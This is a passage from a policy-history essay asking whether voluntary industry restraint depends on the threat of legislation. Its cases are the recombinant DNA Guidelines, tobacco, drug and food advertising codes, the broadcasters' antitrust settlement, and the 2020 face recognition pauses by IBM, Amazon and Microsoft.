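Companies faced other pressures besides the bills, so this does not count strongly against the common view. In January 1977 the Patent Office offered faster decisions to inventors who certified that they had followed the Guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that the government had no statutory power over privately funded laboratories but could offer speed in return for compliance. The terms let inventors depart from the Guidelines to protect trade secrets, and in March 1977, after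 Bumpers objected, the office suspended most of the scheme. Two California researchers also sought a patent on the splicing technique that would have required commercial users to follow the Guidelines. When the NIH issued its revised Guidelines, Califano asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to extend them to companies under their existing powers. Fredrickson called this a helpful way of exploring an alternative to a new law.

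A company that had an accident would also have struggled to explain to a court why it had ignored safety rules that every university followed. Dworkin's warnings about liability applied to companies, which had far more money to lose. The revised Guidelines of 1979 were much looser than the original ones, so compliance became easier just as the threat of a federal law disappeared. After 1978, companies kept following a mild set of rules that let them carry on with most of their research, which is very weak evidence about whether they would have kept up a halt.

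### Why the rules loosened

The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, within months of the bills' failure. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and began to return supervision to universities. The common view predicts this sequence.

Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) gives a political account of the defeat of legislation and the later weakening and eventual dismantling of controls. In her view, Asilomar framed the question as a technical one, which put biologists at the centre of decisions that also served the interests of industry and elite researchers. She treats the agreement that the hazards were small as a product of the same politics, and one of her headings puts "new evidence" in quotation marks.

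Berg and Fredrickson attribute the change to what scientists had learned. Fredrickson says the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their appearance, because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. These experts knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. Both men had an interest in this explanation, since it makes them look reasonable both for adopting their caution and for relaxing it.

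The dates support Wright's reading less than they seem to. The NIH committee began its revision in January 1977, a month before Bumpers introduced the first bill that would have restricted research, and published a complete new draft that September, when a federal law still seemed likely. If restraint had depended on the threat of legislation, it should have tightened in those months. But one critic, the MIT biologist Jonathan King, said that the NIH's director had told a meeting that he wanted the revisions approved before a law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied any political motive and said that the proposals were older than the bill then before Congress.

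King's charge is more plausible than the denial suggests. The Staggers–Rogers bill would have applied the technical sections of the Guidelines, as they stood when it passed, to every laboratory in the country, so loosening the Guidelines first would also have loosened the law. But the committee had started its revision before the bill existed. If the prospect of a law affected the revision, it probably affected how urgently the NIH wanted to finish.

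Individual scientists' changes of mind are better evidence for Fredrickson's account. In August 1974 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's. In April 1977 he wrote to the NIH setting out the evidence for looser ones. He had been among the most cautious people in the field and had shown that he would give up his own work when he thought it dangerous. Reason reports that Berg and Cohen had also come to think their original concerns were greatly overstated.

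But their incentives had changed too. Wald said that some pioneers of the field now sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. The relaxation of the rules also went further than the evidence, because the Falmouth findings concerned K-12 and could not settle what might happen with tumour viruses or other bacteria. The NIH had planned an experiment to measure some of the risks directly, but opponents sued to stop it, and the court did not rule in the government's favour until March 1978. The committee had proposed its looser rules six months earlier, so it can hardly have relied on the results.

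Political pressure influenced the Guidelines. Before approving the revision, Califano's department held a public hearing, met environmental groups, and added more people from outside science to the NIH committee. The power to appoint the committee's members moved from the NIH's director to the Secretary. These changes gave critics a larger part in later decisions but did not stop the rules from loosening.

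The NIH relaxed its guidelines much faster in the early 1980s. By then there was no serious prospect of a federal law, and after nearly a decade of experiments nobody had shown that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone. Faster relaxation would therefore be expected whether the guidelines had been kept strict by the threat of legislation or by scientists' uncertainty about the risks. But several other industrialised countries loosened their rules at about the same time, which is easier to explain by what scientists everywhere had learned than by the failure of bills in Congress.

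## Advertising codes written while laws were pending

The biologists who loosened their rules had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, but cigarette makers had no such evidence. They promised to restrain their advertising in 1964, just after government experts reported that smoking killed people, and the medical evidence against smoking kept growing. Drug companies made a similar promise in 2005 and food companies in 2006, while American officials were considering restrictions. These promises were self-regulation rather than moratoria, because they mostly limited how companies advertised rather than whether they did. But outsiders can check them more easily than most moratoria, because anyone can look at an advertisement.

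### The cigarette makers' code

On 11 January 1964 a committee under the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking contributed substantially to deaths from lung cancer and other diseases. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule that would require companies to put a health warning on every packet and in every advertisement, stop implying that smoking was healthy, and use an approved measurement for any claim about a filter. The FTC also asked the industry to write its own code on advertising that appealed to young people.

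At least five bills on cigarettes were already before Congress. In *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis that draws on his own work in advertising, Pontius (1966) explains why the companies feared the FTC more than these bills. Members of Congress from tobacco states could delay a bill, but the FTC could act within months. It also wanted the warning in advertisements. At the FTC's hearings in March, industry lawyers argued that only Congress could make such rules. The companies were therefore looking to Congress for protection from an agency.

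The tobacco companies had restrained themselves once before, with poor results. In 1963 they stopped advertising in college newspapers and agreed not to aim at young people. That summer a Lucky Strike campaign used the slogan "separates the men from the boys -- but not from the girls", which critics called a flagrant violation of the agreement. The brand's advertising director replied that the campaign was obviously aimed at adults, and nobody had the authority to overrule him.

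Nine cigarette companies announced a new code around the beginning of May 1964. They agreed not to advertise in college publications or comics, or on programmes aimed mainly at people under 21. Smokers in advertisements had to look at least 25 and could not be well-known athletes. Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. An administrator with no ties to the industry would vet advertisements before they ran, and could fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation and publicize the violation. The companies gave the job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey.

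Lost sales do not explain the code well. Manufacturers shipped about 29 billion cigarettes in February 1964, 8.8 billion fewer than a year earlier. But Time's *Tobacco* reported that April shipments were almost 5% higher than in April 1963, so sales had recovered before Meyner's appointment in June. Time had reported that the companies hoped to satisfy their critics by appointing a strong "czar".

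The companies gave the FTC what it had asked for on young people and accepted limits on health claims, but they did not offer a warning. Several members of Congress who had introduced bills against smoking were pleased. Representative Morris Udall, who had sponsored one of the main bills, said the industry deserved commendation. The FTC was not satisfied, and in June its chairman told a House committee that it had already voted to require warnings on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. The chairman of R. J. Reynolds, one of the largest manufacturers, objected that a warning in an advertisement "would subvert the purpose of advertising".

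The House committee's chairman then asked the FTC to wait until Congress had a chance to legislate, and the FTC postponed its first deadline. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on packets from January 1966 and barred the FTC and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. The code had not stopped the FTC, so if it helped the companies at all, it did so by making Congress more willing to stop the FTC.

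### Before and after Meyner

Meyner was strict at first. He told the companies that he would judge the total impression an advertisement made, and he considered letting them show only the packet. By December 1964 he had required changes to most of the advertisements they submitted, which covered more than 150 brands. The code took effect on 1 January 1965, six months before the FTC's rule on advertisements was due. Pontius compared the advertisements of 1964 with those of early 1965.

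| Brand | In 1964 | In early 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Pall Mall | its usual campaign | the same campaign |
| Chesterfield | men climbing mountains | photographs of a farmer, a potter and other customers |
| Newport | "smokes fresher" | "tastes fresher" |
| Philip Morris Multifilter | large pictures of a coconut, the source of the filter's charcoal | renamed Philip Morris Filter, with pictures of contented smokers |
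| Carlton | tar and nicotine figures | "light" and "mild" |
| Camel (television) | an aircrew flies through a hurricane, then smokes in relief | the same pictures, with a script about another day at the office |

Models became older and romance less obvious, but Pontius concluded that the main message of cigarette advertising had not changed. He blamed the agencies' skill at keeping their themes and Meyner's failure to keep his promise to judge the total impression. This is one man's reading, written only a year after the code took effect, but his examples support it. The Camel commercial still linked smoking with courage, and a viewer would hardly have noticed the new words.

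American Tobacco had printed Carlton's tar and nicotine content on the packet, but removed the figures because it understood Meyner's rules to require this. The change made smokers worse off, because those who wanted less tar then had to rely on descriptive words instead of figures.

On 25 March 1966 the FTC reversed its earlier policy and told companies that they could state tar and nicotine content. Within a week Lorillard, one of the nine, had resigned from the code, and it was reportedly preparing a brand that it would promote by its tar figures. Meyner refused to accept the FTC's new policy, but by early May American Tobacco had put tar and nicotine figures back on Carlton.

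The immediate cause of Lorillard's departure was the FTC's letter, though the company also left less than a year after Congress had restricted the FTC's powers, which fits the common view. A company that published tar figures was now doing what the FTC wanted, so leaving the code did not make a new rule more likely. The letter also made leaving more profitable, because the first company to advertise low figures could take customers from the rest. The $100,000 payments could not prevent this, since they applied only to members and a member could resign.

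Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, found that companies regularly violated the code's main provisions, in spirit and in letter, during the 32 years after its adoption. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after setting it up, and left enforcement out entirely when it revised the code in 1990. Throughout those years it cited the code as a reason for governments not to regulate.

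The early dismantling of enforcement fits the common view well, because the 1965 law had just removed the most serious threat. But the companies gave up little even when the threat was at its height, which fits the view less well and left them little to loosen later. The advertisements in the table ran while the FTC still intended to require warnings within months.

### The threat returns

The 1965 law's bar on FTC action expired in July 1969. By then Senator Robert Kennedy had introduced the toughest bills yet on cigarette advertising, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had threatened to keep cigarette commercials off the air. Despite five years of voluntary limits, Congress passed a ban on the commercials, which the president signed in April 1970 and which took effect in 1971.

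In August 1970 the FTC proposed to require tar and nicotine figures in all cigarette advertisements, but it suspended the proposal after the manufacturers agreed to print them voluntarily. This arrangement was better designed than the 1964 code. The figures were easy to check, and the FTC could revive its proposal much faster than Congress could pass a law, so a company that dropped the figures would soon have faced the threat of regulation again.

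The broadcast ban covered only part of tobacco companies' marketing, and the companies moved their spending into discounts, shop displays, branded clothing and payments to retailers. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), advertising fell from 82% of tobacco marketing spending in 1970 to 17% in 1991, while total marketing spending rose from $1.22 billion in 1980 to $4.65 billion in 1991. A 1992 survey found that half of adolescent smokers owned at least one promotional item from a tobacco company.

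The code had covered some of this marketing. Under the 1964 rules, companies could not give free samples to anyone under 21. The Institute of Medicine reported three decades later that samples were poorly monitored, and that companies using contractors to hand them out took no responsibility when minors received them. It also found tobacco billboards next to schools and playgrounds, despite industry standards against placing them there.

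### What the companies wrote in private

Some of the companies' own papers record what they intended, which the order of events alone can't prove. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of smoking policy in West Germany, cites a British American Tobacco memo about a 1969 meeting in Hamburg. At the meeting, the chairman of the West German industry's research institute made clear that manufacturers would give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great. West Germany banned cigarette advertising on television and radio by law in 1974. According to the same history, the law did far less than the industry had expected.

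*The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan from around 2000, when Lebanese officials were discussing an advertising ban. Its writers proposed to decide which practices the companies could give up, "preferably voluntarily", and to have a list ready in case legislators forced the issue. They hoped to settle the matter "for many years to come". Firms reason the same way in Maxwell and colleagues' model, restraining themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is not worthwhile.

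India's tobacco trade body promoted its own advertising code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that staff of several international tobacco companies helped write the code. The trade body then rejected the version that India's advertising standards council proposed, partly because that version would have banned celebrity endorsements.

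These papers are stronger evidence than the dates of events that the threat of legislation can prompt companies to restrain themselves. But they come from a single industry with an unusual record of deceit, so they may not reflect how other companies think. They are also better evidence of what the companies planned to concede than of how long the companies meant to keep those concessions.

### Antitrust law and the broadcasters' code

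Before the cigarette companies announced their code, their lawyer Paul Porter reportedly asked the Justice Department whether it might lead to prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. The department did not answer immediately, and the companies went ahead. A later case against broadcasters showed that their concern was justified.

Most American commercial television stations subscribed to a code written by their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters. Since January 1964, the code had limited cigarette commercials that appealed to the young. It also restricted the minutes of advertising and the number of commercials in each hour, and the number of products in a single commercial. Viewers benefited from fewer interruptions, but if competing stations all agree to sell less advertising time, advertisers can expect to pay more for what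 remains.

The Justice Department sued the broadcasters in June 1979. In March 1982 a federal judge, Harold Greene, ruled that the limit on products in a single commercial was illegal, because it artificially increased the demand for advertising time and favoured advertisers with large budgets. He left the other two limits for trial. The broadcasters settled in July and agreed to stop enforcing all three limits.

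Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the court to preserve the advertising limits for children's programmes. Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, sympathised but refused, writing that any antitrust exemption for a good cause had to come from Congress. Each station could still limit its own advertising, and the FCC could probably write a rule. Although broadcasters could no longer agree on limits among themselves, the settlement let them lobby together for legislation on advertising time.

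The settlement did not cover rules on the content of commercials, but NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported that broadcasting officials thought those rules might be dropped too. The association soon abandoned the rest of the code.

In the models, a pause fails because a company gains too much by breaking it or because the threat of legislation is too weak. The broadcasters' limits ended instead because the government itself challenged the agreement. Drug makers faced the same problem in 1993, when they asked for permission to limit their prices together. The problem is probably worse for a moratorium than for a code about content, since an agreement among competitors to stop selling something is the most extreme limit on quantity. Companies that want everyone to stop may therefore need a law, or at least an antitrust exemption, and may be sincere when they support one.

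### Drug advertising and the waiting period

In 1983, when drug companies had barely begun to advertise prescription medicines directly to the public, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked them to stop while it studied the question. The companies complied until the FDA withdrew its request in 1985. This was a true voluntary moratorium, but a poor test of whether such moratoria depend on the threat of legislation. The FDA already had power over prescription drug advertising and needed no new law to put pressure on a company that refused. The companies were also giving up a type of advertising that few of them had tried. And because the FDA ended the halt itself, the case doesn't show how long they would have complied without the agency's attention.

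By 2005 the companies were advertising heavily on television and had much more to lose from restrictions. Critics said the advertisements pushed new drugs onto patients before doctors understood the risks. PsychiatryOnline reported that Bill Frist, a physician and the Republican Senate majority leader, favoured a moratorium on such advertising and urged individual companies to consider one. Members of Congress were discussing a compulsory waiting period before new drugs could be advertised.

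Two companies responded with waiting periods of their own. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) reported that Bristol-Myers Squibb had stopped advertising new drugs to consumers during their first year on the market. Pfizer promised to spend at least six months educating doctors before it advertised a new product to the public.

The industry's trade body, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), announced 15 "guiding principles" on 2 August 2005. The Tan Sheet's *PhRMA DTC guidelines* reports that PhRMA worked on them with 23 companies. The principles let each company decide how long to spend informing doctors before advertising, and did not set a waiting period in months. PhRMA said it would open an office to collect public comments and publish reports on them. The office had no equivalent of Meyner's veto or his $100,000 payments, and a leader of the American Psychiatric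 Association complained that the principles had no enforcement mechanism.

The FDA held a public hearing on the subject that November. In 2007 Congress passed a major drug safety law without a waiting period for advertisements. PhRMA might have let its principles lapse at that point if they had depended on the threat of legislation, but it revised them in December 2008. *PhRMA Enhances Voluntary Guidelines on Direct to Consumer Advertising* (Ropes & Gray, 2008) describes the changes as strengthening self-regulation. However, if companies can ignore the principles, stronger wording places no burden on them.

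Arnold and Oakley (2013), in *The Politics and Strategy of Industry Self-Regulation*, followed the advertising of erectile dysfunction drugs over four years to check whether companies ignored the code. They found that five leading companies consistently failed to comply with its principles, although the companies' leaders had pledged to do so. They argue that the principles were a strategy to block new federal rules. *Sex, lies and television?*, a summary from Arnold's university, UNC Charlotte, quotes the study's description of the industry's self-regulation as "an industry-sponsored ruse". Arnold and Oakley add that the industry was meanwhile lobbying European regulators to permit the same type of advertising, so a respectable American code was useful abroad even after Congress lost interest.

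The study is strong evidence about those five companies but weaker evidence about the industry. Advertisements for erectile dysfunction drugs are unusually likely to break a rule about keeping adult material away from children, so companies may have complied better when advertising cholesterol drugs, for example. The study period also began after the principles were in force, so the study doesn't show whether the companies complied at first. If they never did, the fading threat of legislation can't have caused the breaches, and the companies promised restraint that they mostly didn't practice.

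### Food advertising to children

At the end of 2005 the Institute of Medicine told food companies to shift their children's television advertising towards healthier products. It said Congress should make the change compulsory if voluntary efforts failed. In November 2006 ten large food and drink companies joined a scheme run by the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business group, under which each company published its own pledge. Each company could choose its own definition of a healthy product, so most could pick one that suited what they already sold.

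The FTC later found that companies had spent about $2.1 billion on marketing food to children and teenagers in 2006 and about $1.8 billion in 2009. Television accounted for much of the fall, while spending online and on mobile phones rose by about half. The pledges may have contributed to the fall, as may the recession and the move of advertising to the internet, where a dollar reaches more children.

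In 2009 Congress told four agencies, including the FTC, to develop nutrition standards for food marketed to children. In April 2011 the agencies proposed standards that were explicitly voluntary. Nestle (2011), in *How Washington gives marketing to kids a free pass*, reports that David Vladeck, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said the FTC did not plan to sue companies that declined to adopt them.

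The industry fought the proposal as if it were a law. Opponents predicted that most food marketing to children would disappear. The Republican Policy Committee's *Reg Spotlight* (2011) called the principles sweeping restrictions "under the guise of" a voluntary proposal. Their fear had some basis, because anyone could have measured the companies' own pledges against an official standard, and a future Congress could have copied that standard into a bill, as Lederberg feared legislators would do with the Asilomar rules.

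In October the FTC told Congress that the agencies were substantially modifying their recommendations. In December Congress still added a spending-bill clause that barred the FTC from using its funds to finish the report without a cost-benefit analysis, as Food Politics' *Congress caves in again. Delays IWG recommendations* recounts. The agencies never published a final version.

In July 2011, less than three months after the agencies published the proposal, the industry scheme replaced the separate definitions with a single nutrition standard, which was milder than the agencies' version and would take effect at the end of 2013. Congress killed the proposal five months later, but the companies still adopted the new standard on schedule. The common view requires that companies tighten their rules under pressure and loosen them when the pressure ends, and only the tightening happened here.

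The standard survived for several reasons. Companies had two and a half years to change recipes, and once they had reformulated a cereal, they had no reason to put the sugar back just because a federal report was abandoned. A company that broke a published pledge could also face an FTC charge of deceiving the public, whether or not Congress acted. And the standard restricted which products companies could advertise to children without reducing the number of advertisements, so it cost them much less than a halt would have.

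A more recent case comes from Britain, where a ban on television advertisements for less healthy food before 9 p.m., and on paid online advertisements for it at any time, was due to start on 1 October 2025. In May the government postponed it to 5 January 2026 so that it could make clear that companies could still advertise a brand without showing a restricted product. Advertisers and broadcasters promised to follow the restrictions from October anyway. They could not have been trying to prevent the law, since Parliament had passed it in 2022. But they had just won a concession on its scope, and three months of early compliance was little to give in return.

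## Companies that stopped selling face recognition to police

The advertising codes still let companies sell their products, but in June 2020 three American technology companies gave up sales of face recognition, or said they would. Within four days, IBM left the general market for the technology, Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police. All three addressed Congress when they announced their decisions, and none has formally reversed its decision, so the cases show what companies do after Congress has lost interest.

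Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database. Police mostly use it to identify people in pictures, for example by comparing a still from a shop's camera with mugshots.

### Three announcements in four days

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the killing of George Floyd set off protests, Democrats in Congress introduced the Justice in Policing Act, a broad police reform bill. The same day IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five of the bill's backers that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (full text in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*). Most of the letter was about police misconduct and job training, but Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) focused on its single paragraph about face recognition.

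On 10 June Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium on police use" of Rekognition, exempting organisations such as Thorn that use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

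| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gave up | general-purpose face recognition, for all customers | police use of Rekognition | sales to US police departments |
| Police business at the time | not stated | some local departments | none |
| When the halt would end | no end given | after one year | when a suitable national law passed |
| Link to a law | a letter to the bill's backers, with no condition | time for Congress to write rules | no sales before the law |

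None of the three companies offered restraint in exchange for avoiding legislation, as firms do in the economists' models. Microsoft made the law a condition of selling, so its halt would have ended if a statute passed and would continue indefinitely if every bill failed. Amazon also presented its pause as a wait for rules. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, hoped to resume sales once Congress had done more to prevent abuses.

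Both companies had commercial reasons to want such a law. Earlier that year, Microsoft had supported a Washington State law that let the police use face recognition subject to rules. A similar federal law would have made the business more respectable, and might have overridden stricter state laws. Smith also warned that responsible companies could "cede this market" to competitors, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. "We need Congress to act, not just tech companies alone," he said.

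### How much a bill could explain

Amazon changed its position abruptly. In February 2020 Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, was still defending police use of Rekognition. According to Amazon's 2022 proxy statement, AWS was consulting police customers and civil society groups in early 2020 on new contract terms that would require police forces to publicly disclose their use of face recognition. A company that intends to stop selling to the police has little reason to do that, so Amazon probably decided to stop late in the spring.

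Most of the pressure on Amazon began in 2018, well before its 2020 pause. That year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, revealed that Amazon was selling its face recognition software, Rekognition, to police. In the summer, it ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Demands from Amazon's staff and shareholders also began that year, as did petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures, according to Privacy SOS. The ACLU (2020) noted that Amazon had resisted for two years.

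The research on accuracy was not new either. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that IBM's software got the sex wrong for almost 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men when classifying photographs, which is a different task from matching faces. According to Consumer Reports, a government laboratory later confirmed the general finding. Amazon's two-paragraph announcement did not mention accuracy. If accuracy had been the reason for stopping, the company should have considered resuming sales as the software improved.

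Senators Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley had already introduced a face recognition bill in February 2020, the month when Jassy defended police use. It would have halted government use until a commission had recommended limits, and it had no visible effect on Amazon. The June bill was more likely to pass but would have done less to Amazon's business. Its limits applied to federal officers and included a ban on using the software with body cameras, according to Michigan Public. Amazon's known police customers were local, and the bill would not have stopped the company from selling Rekognition to a city police department. Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, so even this modest law was unlikely.

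The protests were new, and they made police contracts embarrassing as well as prompting the bill. Rivalry between the companies may also have mattered. Government Technology wrote that Microsoft was "now on board as well", which shows that reporters were already counting the companies that had stopped. Unlike in the three-firm example, each announcement probably made it more awkward for the remaining companies to keep selling. This can happen when a company's reputation is worth more to it than the product.

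The prospect of a law shaped the terms of these moratoria. Without a bill to refer to, Amazon would have needed another reason to set its pause at one year, and Microsoft president Brad Smith's condition that a national law come first would have sounded like a refusal to sell at all.

### What became of the bills

| Bill | First introduced | What it would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act | February 2020 | halted government use until a commission recommended limits, with an exception for warrants | no vote |
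| Justice in Policing Act | June 2020 | limited use by federal officers, among many changes to policing | passed the House in 2020 and 2021; never passed the Senate |
| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | June 2020 | barred federal agencies from using it until Congress expressly allowed it; withheld some grants from states and cities without a similar ban | reintroduced in 2021 and 2023; no vote |
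| Facial Recognition Act | September 2022 | required a warrant for most police searches | no vote |

Senator Edward Markey and his co-sponsors introduced the moratorium bill two weeks after the companies' announcements. The companies' restraint would not have made the bill unnecessary, because it would have bound government agencies directly, and police could still have bought the software from other vendors.

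IBM continued to support the policing bill. Padilla (2021), an IBM vice president, urged Congress to pass it in a letter of 1 March 2021, two days before the House passed it for the second time. His four reasons concerned police misconduct and the use of force, not face recognition. Senate negotiations over the bill collapsed that September.

From then on, Congress had no serious prospect of passing a law on police face recognition. In February 2026 Markey, Merkley and two colleagues introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection from using the technology. But the bill posed little threat to companies, because Republicans controlled Congress and the administration was expanding its use of the technology.

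### Amazon extends its pause

Amazon's one-year pause on police use of its face recognition software was due to end on 10 June 2021. In May the company extended it "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*). It did not say why or for how long, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. Congress had not passed a law on face recognition and did not appear close to doing so, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

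Amazon's pause on selling face recognition to police does not seem to have depended on the threat of legislation. If it had, Amazon would probably have let the pause lapse when its term ran out, which it could have done without breaking a promise. Senators were still negotiating over the policing bill in May 2021, but those talks failed in September. The pause was still in Amazon's contract terms nearly five years later, although there was no plausible federal threat during that period.

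The argument is stronger for state and local law. Several cities had banned police use of face recognition by the time of the extension, and King County, Washington, where Amazon has one of its main offices, was considering a ban, which it adopted two weeks later. Amazon may have expected more places to follow. But some governments soon loosened their laws, and Amazon did not resume sales in response. Virginia barred its local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval from July 2021, then let them use it again, under conditions, a year later. New Orleans also relaxed its ban in 2022. Local bans also restrict the police rather than the vendor, so a company could obey all of them and still sell wherever the law allowed it.

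Amazon had little revenue to lose by continuing its moratorium. Orlando, one of two police departments in an early Amazon pilot, ended its test in 2018 (Detrick, 2018, *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*). The best-known police user, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, the Washington Post reported in 2019. Nobody outside the company knew how many police agencies used Rekognition (Khalili, *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*), but even several hundred customers of that size would have brought in almost nothing compared with AWS's sales of about $45 billion in 2020.

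Resuming sales would have harmed Amazon more than extending the moratorium. The ACLU, which welcomed the extension, had been organising against the sales with nearly 100 other groups since 2018. A jury had convicted George Floyd's killer of murder four weeks before the announcement. Reporters were also covering police arrests of Black men based on false matches. Detroit's police chief blamed one such arrest on "sloppy" detective work rather than the software, but a vendor would not want to debate that in public.

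The small revenue at stake and concern for reputation together explain well why Amazon extended its pause on police use of its face recognition software, and why the pause did not need a law to sustain it. The same factors explain why British insurers kept renewing their promise on genetic tests. It remains unclear what Amazon would have done if police contracts had been worth billions.

### What the pauses still cover

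Amazon's pause covers less than its announcement suggested. Under AWS terms from May 2026, the moratorium applies to the use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", but not to searches for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that an archived copy of the terms from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and that a copy from 26 June already limited it to criminal investigations.

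If that narrowed the moratorium, it came too early to fit the common view, because the House passed the policing bill on 25 June and the threat of legislation was near its height. But the company's lawyers may just have been putting a two-paragraph announcement into contract language for the first time.

The larger gap concerns federal agencies. AWS's terms do not define "police departments", but they do define a "Law Enforcement Agency" as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution. Such agencies may use face comparison in criminal investigations if they meet certain conditions. For instance, a trained person must check a match before anyone acts on it, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the software. AWS had been drafting these rules before the protests, so they may be left over from that plan. Together, though, the two clauses leave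 room for a federal agency to use face comparison in criminal investigations even though a city police department cannot.

In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project with Amazon's Rekognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The FBI planned to search images and videos for things such as nudity, weapons and explosives, and wouldn't tell Computer Weekly whether it could use the face functions. S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York campaign group, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces. The disclosure doesn't conclusively show which side is right.

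A more recent project clearly does involve faces. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners, is considering using Rekognition to check each new prisoner's face against its existing records and avoid duplicates. The project was still in development or acquisition when the Justice Department listed it. FedScoop could not tell whether it would violate the moratorium, and AWS did not comment. It probably would not violate the terms as written, because the Marshals Service is not a police department in the ordinary sense and record-keeping is not a criminal investigation.

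The pause may also be weaker outside the United States. Amazon executives say they have kept it worldwide, but a former employee, Charles Forrest, claims in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police, which Amazon denies, as Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports. If the executives are right, Amazon has withheld the service even from police forces that no American bill could have covered.

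Microsoft has added restrictions since 2020. Since June 2022, new customers have had to apply for access to its face recognition services and explain their intended use, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In May 2024, the company extended its ban on face recognition for US police to the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reports that Microsoft mistakenly left the words "for facial recognition purposes" out of the first version of the ban. The same rules forbid police anywhere to use the service for real-time face recognition on body or dashboard cameras, and Microsoft had earlier refused a California police department's request to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

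Microsoft's *Transparency note* for its face service still cites the June 2020 promise. By May 2026 Microsoft also required anyone setting up the service to agree not to use it by or for an American police department. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* refers more narrowly to "a state or local police department", so federal agencies may fall outside the promise, as they seem to at Amazon. Documents the ACLU published a week after Smith's announcement showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency.

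Microsoft tightened its restrictions on selling face recognition to police between 2022 and 2024, while Congress took no action. That counts against the common view that voluntary moratoria depend on the threat of legislation, though Microsoft had never sold the technology to police in the United States.

IBM's 2020 letter to Congress said only that it no longer sold "general purpose" face recognition. In 2023 the Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British journalism unit, reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a system for the British Home Office that would let police and immigration officers match fingerprints and photographs. IBM said that this was consistent with its letter, because the system did not process video and could not be used to pick faces out of a crowd. On a literal reading, IBM was right. But the letter had led most readers to think that IBM was leaving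 the business, and a government database that helps police identify suspects is a central use of face recognition. Parliament had not been considering a bill to restrict the technology, so IBM was not responding to the failure of one in Britain. The contract was much larger than anything Amazon is known to have given up.

### What the police used instead

Specialist vendors were the main suppliers of face recognition to American police, and they kept selling it after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft paused their sales in 2020. Detroit had spent an estimated $1.8 million on its system since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020.

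The best-known specialist is Clearview AI, which collects photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. The Marshals Service uses it to find leads on suspects, and CBP has agreed to buy 15 licences for its intelligence staff, with access to more than 60 billion images, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. Clearview accepted limits in 2022, when it settled an ACLU lawsuit brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years, or to most private companies anywhere. Clearview had not volunteered any limits, but an existing law made it give up more business than the three companies that paused sales voluntarily had lost by doing so.

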